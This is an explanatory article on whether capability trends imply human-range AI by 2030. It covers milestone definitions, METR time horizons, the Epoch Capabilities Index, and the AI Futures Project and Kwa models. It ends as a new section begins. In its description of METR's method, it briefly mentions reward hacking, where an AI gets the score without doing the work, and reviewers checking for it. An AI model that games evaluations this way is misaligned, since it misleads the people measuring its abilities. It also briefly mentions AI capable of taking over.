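# Human-range AI by 2030: whether capability trends imply the date, and how to read scenario plans built on it

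## What does it mean to say that human-range AI will arrive by 2030?

Human-range AI is AI whose abilities across cognitive work lie between those of ordinary skilled people and those of the best human experts. Many forecasts and plans put its arrival at about 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, or by 2030. In December 2025, a combined forecast from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds of AGI by 2030, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*.

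AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades, so people can't usefully argue about a date until it is tied to a specific milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warned that even for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

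### The milestones in order

The Automated Coder (AC) comes first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for coding. If a researcher at that company wanted to try a new training method on a small model, the AC would write the code, connect it to the company's data, find the bug that crashed the run overnight and return the results. The researcher would still decide what to try and whether the results mean anything.

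The definition compares AI working without engineers to engineers working without AI. A company could therefore reach the milestone and still employ engineers who add something. The milestone also differs from the one behind *AI 2027*, the "superhuman coder". The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* required that system to complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The 2025 forecasts and the later ones therefore give dates for slightly different events.

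The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes next. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The SAR has research taste, which the AC may lack. Research taste is the project's term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Suppose the company has two hundred ideas but only enough computing power for ten experiments. The SAR picks the ten, notices that the third result undercuts the reasoning behind the remaining seven, and rewrites the list.

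Cotra sets a different bar for full automation of AI research: if the leading company fired its whole technical staff, its progress would slow by less than 25%. This test compares AI alone with people and AI working together. Suppose a company's research moves at speed 1 with both, 0.6 with the AI alone, and 0.3 with the best humans alone. The AI is a SAR, but it fails Cotra's test because firing the staff would slow progress by 40%.

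Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A single system would be better than the leading specialist at diagnosing a rare blood disease, the best tax lawyers at tax law, and the best structural engineers at designing a bridge. Estimating an AI's skill at everything from its skill at AI research takes some guesswork, and the AI Futures Project calls its own conversion "very rough".

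Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project defines "far better" as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is at least twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional stands at 0 and the best human at 1, superintelligence begins at 3. Such a system might take a week to find the cause of, and a treatment for, a disease that specialists have studied for a generation without success, using reasoning that would take them years to check. Some writers use a lower threshold. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese software and consulting company, uses "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms the best experts in every field, which is TED-AI.

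The human range is the span of general ability that ends where TED-AI begins. An AI low in this range could draft a commercial lease, prepare a small firm's accounts and plan a marketing campaign about as well as a competent person in each trade. The AC and the SAR don't have a fixed place on this scale, because their definitions concern one industry. An AI could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be worse than an ordinary paralegal at paralegal work. But forecasters expect the AC and the SAR to come before TED-AI, partly because they expect companies to reach TED-AI by automating AI research.

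### Why one forecaster gives several dates

Each step has its own obstacles. Once an AC exists, the wait for a SAR depends on how much faster coding speeds up research while computing power for experiments is still scarce, how good the AI's research taste is, and how quickly that taste improves. After the SAR, the pace of progress depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about when coding will be automated but very unsure about when the later steps will follow.

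Small disagreements over these quantities produce large differences in the dates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran the model with the settings of a colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, changing only the rate at which AI gets better at research taste, from 3.0 to Lifland's own 2.1. The time from AC to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75. The AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's overall view in December 2025 was less definite than either figure, with a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the AC within a year, a 60% chance that it would within three years, and so a 40% chance that it would take longer. Someone with those beliefs can consistently name one year for the AC and a much later one for superintelligence. The group's forecasts of November 2026 show the same spread. Every author thought a SAR likely during 2027, but none gave TED-AI more than a 65% chance before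 2028.

### Most likely year, median year and "possible by"

Even for a single milestone, "the date" can mean several things. Take an invented forecaster who spreads the chances for human-range AI like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 8% | 51% |
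| 2032–2035 | 20% | 71% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 86% |
| Later or never | 14% | |

The modal date, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median date, by which the forecaster gives even odds of arrival, is 2031. The forecaster can also call human-range AI "possible by 2027", because they give that an 8% chance. Although 2028 is the most likely year, they think human-range AI will probably not arrive by 2030, because they put the chance at 43%. The forecast has no average date, because part of the probability is on "never".

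AI forecasts tend to have this right-skewed shape, with probability bunched in the early years and trailing off over decades. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and the human research workforce to grow more slowly in later years, so if the milestone doesn't come during the years of fast growth, the remaining probability is spread thinly over many slower ones. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the AC put the 10% point in mid-2027, the median five years later in mid-2032, and the 90% point more than fifty years after that, in 2085.

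"Possible by 2030" is the weakest of these statements. Without a number attached, nothing that happens could count against it.

Most forecasts of this kind are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a treaty or an industry-wide pause delayed the milestone, that wouldn't show the forecast to be wrong, because its condition wouldn't have been met. But if the milestone comes late because chips run short or investors lose interest, the forecast was too early.

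The condition can make a big difference to the probability. Suppose the chance of human-range AI by 2030 is 60% if nobody slows down, and there's a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to push it past that year. The chance that it actually arrives by 2030 is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, so it goes from likely to unlikely even though the assumptions about the technology are the same. The word "substantial" also leaves some room for dispute, since a regulation that delays the companies by three months may or may not qualify.

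### Three meanings of 2030

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story with specific dates in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. It has one ending in which the United States and China keep racing and another in which development slows. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they later added a note that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

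In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two countries agree in 2029 to stop racing and hold off superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but does predict that the effects it describes would follow if governments adopted the plan.

People who discuss Plan A use "2030" to mean three different things. In the post that launched the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, it is the year superintelligence would have arrived ("in 2030, to be precise") if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. That would require AI to have passed through the human range by then.

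The timeline on the scenario's own site uses 2030 for an earlier milestone. Hamamoto reports from the site's notes that 2030 is when AI research and development would be fully automated without intervention, and that the authors chose it because, when the work began, one of them, Thomas Larsen, gave roughly even odds of progress at least that fast. This is a weaker claim, because full automation of AI research concerns one occupation, and someone can expect it in 2030 while expecting superintelligence several years later. Both can happen in the same year only if the second follows within months, which is a separate forecast on which the authors disagree.

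In the scenario, AI research restarts in 2030 under common rules after a pause. AI then rises through the human range until 2035, when it matches top experts in every field and the signatories halt again. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and rate. In this sense, 2030 is a date in a proposed treaty's schedule, and no trend could confirm or refute it because it depends on what governments decide. By Lifland's estimates, which Hamamoto reproduces, Plan A would also lengthen the time between an AC and an AI capable of taking over from about one year in an open race to about six.

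Whether capability trends imply arrival by 2030 is therefore a question about the path without a deal, and it needs separate answers for superintelligence, automated research and human-range AI in general.

### When a trend implies a date

Revenue makes a good first test because it is easy to extrapolate. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' yearly revenue was about $20 billion and growing roughly 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this extrapolation some weight, but not much, noting that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

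For a trend to imply that a milestone arrives by 2030, three things have to be true:

1. Someone has measured a quantity that rises with the ability in question, over a long enough period to establish its rate of growth.
2. The milestone corresponds to some particular value of that quantity, the threshold, and the forecaster has grounds for saying roughly what the value is.
3. There is a reason to expect growth to continue, at the measured rate or at one that changes in a stated way, until the quantity reaches the threshold.

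Revenue meets the first condition but meets the others poorly. The time horizon, the measure forecasters rely on most, does better. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has tracked it mainly on software work. The threshold is still a matter of judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) records that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary for an AC from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, after being impressed by a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Lifland and colleagues had conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC. Human-range AI must also handle law, medicine and everything else, and a measurement of coding can't show whether an AI does.

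On the third condition, the AI Futures Project says that limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment could slow the trend, while AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. Anyone who infers a 2030 date from the trend has to explain which of these will be stronger until then, and why.

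## What do the capability trends measure, and how fast are they rising?

Forecasters who extrapolate trends towards human-range AI rely mainly on two metrics. METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score.

Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before. METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has climbed about 14 points a year since September 2024 and reached a record 174 in November 2026. Both mostly test programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can mark.

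### How METR times its tasks

METR takes its tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and adds a set of shorter software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. For example, a model might have to write a function that does a certain job or train an image classifier. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work between them.

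METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

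METR's task lengths reflect how long the work takes people who are new to it, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code would be quicker, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need.

The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unattended. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

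### From success rates to a horizon

METR runs each AI six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the AI gets the score without doing the work. METR then fits a curve that links the AI's probability of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*. Nguyen and Fithian write it as:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α is the AI's overall strength and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length *t* at which log₂ *t* equals α/β.

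The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. At *p* = 80%, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the task has to be shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β. A hypothetical AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about two hours and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could greatly change the result.

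METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. If β is the same for every AI, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate. METR has tried a version of the fit with a common β, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the original in almost every test they ran.

An AI that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent, by Nguyen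 and Fithian's calculation. Running the AI again on a task it has failed therefore helps less than it would if every run had a 50% chance of success.

The curve also depends on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

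This has little effect on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's underlying ability without converting it to human time, and those scores, once rescaled, almost match METR's published horizons. The steady rise in ability looks real. The conversion into hours is less certain, and they see no reason to assume that the same relationship will hold for tasks longer than those METR has tested. Forecasts that use a number of hours as the threshold for a milestone are subject to the same uncertainty.

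### How uncertain the horizons are

Time-horizon estimates for the strongest AIs have very wide error bars. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which success falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks in the set, so the estimate depended on a handful of long ones.

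The human completion times are also least reliable for those long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that in the version of the test METR released in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the need for longer tasks, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

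The growth rate of AI time horizons is much better established than their level. If every human time were double its true value, every AI's horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

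ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they would have if the people who timed the easy tasks had done them. The measured horizons of recent AIs would then be too low, and actual growth would be faster than the published figure.

### Three task sets, several doubling times

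METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best public AI had a horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better. METR estimates each AI's horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential.

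Version 1.1, in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which made only a small difference. The additional long tasks narrowed the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

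Version 1.1 also gave a different speed of progress:

| Tasks | AIs covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Original, with later AIs added | since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| Version 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Original, with later AIs added | since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| Version 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
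| November 2026 | public AIs up to that date | about 3.6 months |

For AIs released since 2023, the doubling time was a fifth shorter under version 1.1. The new tasks, new testing software and random variation between runs all moved the horizons, and METR fitted the two trends to overlapping but not identical sets of AIs. The oldest AIs scored lower under version 1.1 and the newest scored higher. The horizon for GPT-4's first version fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. Their releases were about 32 months apart, so the same two AIs alone imply a doubling time of 5.6 months on the old tasks and 5.0 on the new ones. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. Since the two sets share most of their tasks, an entirely new set could change the doubling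 time more.

METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues found that public AIs reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, AIs usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

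The 3.6 months comes from comparing AIs that took the same tests, which is safer than comparing the 27 hours with the 12 hours that METR gave Opus 4.6 in February. The latter comparison would give little more than one doubling in nine months and suggest that progress had slowed to about its pre-2024 pace. But those two numbers come from different tasks, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that 27 hours falls well inside it.

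How much acceleration that figure shows depends on the comparison. It is about half the original paper's seven months, but it falls between the two version 1.1 figures of 4.3 months for AIs released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. So there is good evidence that the time horizon has been growing much faster than before 2024, but these numbers don't show that its growth sped up again during 2026.

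### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI built its index to address a different problem. Once every leading AI scores 95% on a test, their scores no longer show which is most capable. A harder test can show this, but nobody has run the older AIs on it.

AIs that have taken more than one test make it possible to compare scores across tests. Suppose AI A scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, while AI B takes only the new one and scores 60%. A's two scores show how much harder the new test is, which puts B on the same scale as AIs that took only the old one.

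*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, does this for all the AIs and tests at once. It gives every AI a capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on a single scale. An AI's expected score on a benchmark is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

An AI whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *s*, describes how quickly scores rise from near zero to near 100% as AIs improve, and it differs between benchmarks.

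METR's curve has the same S-shape. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on human working time, while Epoch AI infers it entirely from how AIs perform. Epoch AI's index can therefore include almost any test scored between 0 and 1, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum score.

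By Epoch AI's count, the index combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, later put the number at more than 50. An AI needs results on at least four of the benchmarks to get a score.

Some of those results come from the companies that made the AIs, which can choose what to publish and can train their AIs with particular tests in mind. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit selective publication, but concedes that training for particular tests could still inflate some scores. It also recalculates the whole index as results come in, so an AI's score can change after publication.

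A single overall score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress.

### How fast the index is rising

Epoch AI dates the current trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, AIs trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier has since risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year. AIs without this training have improved by 6 points a year.

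In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for when the frontier's rate of improvement changed, regardless of which kind of AI was leading. It found that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less reliable because the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set the record of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. A line that starts from the first reasoning model, o1-mini, at 137 and rises by 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then. Starting from o1, at 143 in December 2024, gives about 169. The record is five to seven points above the trend, or four to six months ahead of it. The trend may have sped up, but two AIs released in the same month are weak evidence that it has.

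### Do the two measures agree?

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024, by roughly the same amount. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The earlier rate of 8 points a year would therefore double the horizon every seven and a half months, and the later rate of 15 points would double it every four. METR's figures are about seven months for the long-run trend and 4.3 months for AIs since 2023. Some agreement is expected because Epoch AI derived the conversion by comparing the two series, but the same conversion might not have fit both periods.

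It also explains why one measure grows exponentially and the other in a straight line. If every 5 points on the second measure correspond to a doubling of the first, a steady gain in points means the first doubles at regular intervals.

The timing matches less well. Epoch AI dated the speed-up in METR's series to October 2024, six months after the one in its own index. Few leading AIs are released in any six months, so this gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The speed-ups also differed in size. Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose by 40% in METR's series, while it nearly doubled in the index.

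A larger reservation is that the two measures aren't independent, because they test many of the same AIs on similar kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics results, but not in WeirdML, which tests AIs on unusual machine-learning problems. That might be because WeirdML gives the AIs no outside tools, a setting that recent training has neglected, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

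The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have put a lot of effort into both, and both suit reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This method needs a quick and reliable way to tell which answers are correct. A computer can run a program or check a sum in seconds, but it can't easily tell whether a research direction was worth a year's work. Epoch AI warned that progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much.

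METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's trial with video understanding, where the time a task took people barely predicted whether AI could do it, and to a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak link across a broad range of paid work. In fields where long tasks aren't reliably harder for AI than short ones, a 27-hour horizon has no clear meaning.

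A high ECI score doesn't prove general competence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two AIs at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Neither series can show why progress sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI itself was responsible.

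METR's November update tried to fill some of this gap with tasks that call for judgment. In one, AIs designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, AIs did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated newer AIs such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, where a year earlier AIs had been "clearly below the bar". We can't calculate a doubling time from a change in verbal grades, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish.

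## How is a trend turned into a date, and does it give 2030?

The simplest way to get a date out of the time horizon is to count the doublings that remain. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the number of months. The best public AIs had a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If the threshold is one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 74-fold, which takes 6.2 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that takes 22 months, which gives a date of October 2028. At the older doubling time of seven months, the date is July 2030.

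| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One work-year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten work-years | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |
| A hundred work-years | 12.9 | September 2030 | May 2034 |

Two of the eight dates fall in 2030. One combines a fast trend, doubling every 3.6 months, with a threshold of 100 work-years, and the other combines a slow trend, doubling every seven months, with a threshold of one work-year. Two forecasters who both name 2030 may therefore disagree about both the trend and the threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, any threshold from about 18 to 180 work-years gives a date in 2030. At seven months, the range is about half a work-year to just under two.

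The starting horizon matters least. If METR's 27 hours were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by one doubling. A tenfold change in the threshold moves it by 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the fast rate and almost two at the slow one. Forecasters disagree about the threshold by much more than a factor of ten. For the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland set it at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half, according to titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a review by a pseudonymous computational physicist. In the AI Futures Project's post of December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those two thresholds are the top and bottom rows of the table, and their dates are three years apart at the fast rate and six at the slow one.

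The horizon threshold for an Automated Coder (AC) is a guess, because nobody has yet built an AC whose horizon could be measured. The doubling time, by contrast, is something METR can check whenever a company releases a new AI.

Choosing a doubling time also takes some judgment. The AI Futures Project offers a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. The fast trend began in 2024, so by this rule it would last until some time in 2029. That period includes the first two dates in the fast column and barely includes the third, but it ends before 2030.

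The date also depends on the success rate required. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon, while the AI Futures Project sets its thresholds at 80%. If the 80% horizon were a fifth as long (an invented but plausible ratio), reaching any threshold would take another 2.3 doublings. At the fast rate, the date for a one-work-year horizon would then move from October 2028 to June 2029.

All of these are dates for the automation of coding, not for human-range AI in general.

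### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 starts from the same calculation but drops the assumption that the horizon doubles at fixed intervals. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland told Daniel Filan that computing power and research staff won't keep growing at their recent rates, and that a trend measured while they were growing quickly is likely to slow when they do.

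So the model tracks the horizon against effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. If a company trains its next AI with three times the computing power and methods four times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold.

To illustrate the difference this makes with invented numbers, suppose the horizon doubles with every 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The horizon then doubles every 3.6 months and reaches one work-year in October 2028, as in the table. If growth in effective compute halves after the first year, the date moves to August 2029, even though each doubling still takes the same 0.3 orders of magnitude.

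The next step is to set the anchor. The forecaster picks the time horizon that an AC would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute it would take to reach it. The last step no longer uses the time horizon and predicts when the leading company will have that much effective compute.

#### Doublings that get easier

In the model, each doubling of the horizon can also take less effective compute than the one before. This is called superexponential growth because it outpaces any steady exponential. Lifland's main argument for it is that AI should eventually beat people at coding tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity.

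A second argument is about skills. An AI has to learn many different things to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks it mostly has to get a bit better at planning and at noticing and correcting mistakes, which it must already do well. Lifland conceded on AXRP that this argument is hard to state in a formally sound way. He set the parameter by estimating how much harder various jumps were, without looking at what his estimates implied for the date, and then gave some weight to how well the result fitted past data. He gives superexponential growth a 90% probability, with wide uncertainty about how strong it is.

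In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reported that this one parameter could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and kept his other settings, the date moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the plain exponential gave 2030. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept the other settings, because the change also alters what a horizon of a given length means.

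#### Feedback from automated research

AI that writes code speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the model, a company's research effort depends on how many experiments it can run and how well it chooses them. This effort accumulates into a research stock, and a larger stock produces better software, with diminishing returns. To make its software ten times as efficient, the company must increase this stock by β orders of magnitude, so a higher β means returns diminish faster. Lifland estimates β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and matching its results to what happened.

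Lifland told AXRP that with unlimited coding labour and today's research taste, the speedup from faster coding levels off at about 15-fold, because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Improvements in research taste keep helping for longer, since doubling it doubles the value of every experiment.

Taste alone could drive an explosion, with each round of improvement coming faster than the last, if a second parameter, M, is greater than β. M is the number of orders of magnitude of research effort that better taste adds for each tenfold gain in software efficiency. With Lifland's median settings of December 2025, M was less than β, and each doubling of the speedup would have taken 20% longer than the one before if only taste had been improving. However, successive doublings got faster in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. This loop has most of its effect after the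 AC arrives, so it affects the date of superintelligence more than the date of automated coding.

The model runs thousands of times with different settings drawn from each forecaster's ranges. Lifland's ranges gave a median of late 2030 for the AC. He then moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out.

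#### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to support a parameter that could shift the answer by two decades, and built a smaller model without it. This model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*. People do the rest, and AI works fast enough never to delay them, so the same staff finish the work 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast. Kwa estimated that *f* was between a quarter and a half in January 2026, which gives a speedup of between 1.33 and 2. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

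The median date for 99% automation was 2032. Kwa made several assumptions that push the date later, ruling out both full automation and superexponential growth. The date depended mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable an AI must be to automate the next share of the work. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

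That is some reassurance that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the strangest part of the larger model, but it isn't strong evidence for 2032 in particular. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and described the inputs as educated guesses. The model is also hard to test against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

### When no finite horizon is long enough

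In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed two "huge weaknesses" of their original method: people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, and it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC at all.

The second problem comes from what a horizon means. On the reading Kokotajlo finds most natural, an AI with a one-year horizon is a better choice than a person for coding tasks much shorter than a year, and a worse choice for tasks much longer. People would still do the longest projects, so the AI wouldn't have fully replaced them. The same is true of a ten-year or hundred-year horizon, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

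If the threshold is infinite, every date in the table becomes "never", and only a superexponential curve can reach it. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction α less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by α. Starting in November 2026 with a doubling of 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029 if α is 10%, in November 2032 if it's 5%, and in November 2041 if it's 2%. The date no longer depends on a finite threshold, but it now depends on α, which nobody has measured either.

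The threshold may not have to be infinite, though. The AC is defined by whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI. A company could choose to keep the AI even if people were still better at ten-year projects, since it may have few such projects and could split them up.

METR's method also makes an infinite horizon hard to interpret, because METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, regardless of how likely a person would be to complete it. Filan gave an extreme example on AXRP. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and an AI succeeds 30% of the time, the AI's 50% horizon on such tasks is less than an hour, even though it's far better at them than almost everyone. An AI could therefore overtake people at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon.

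### Coding uplift as an anchor

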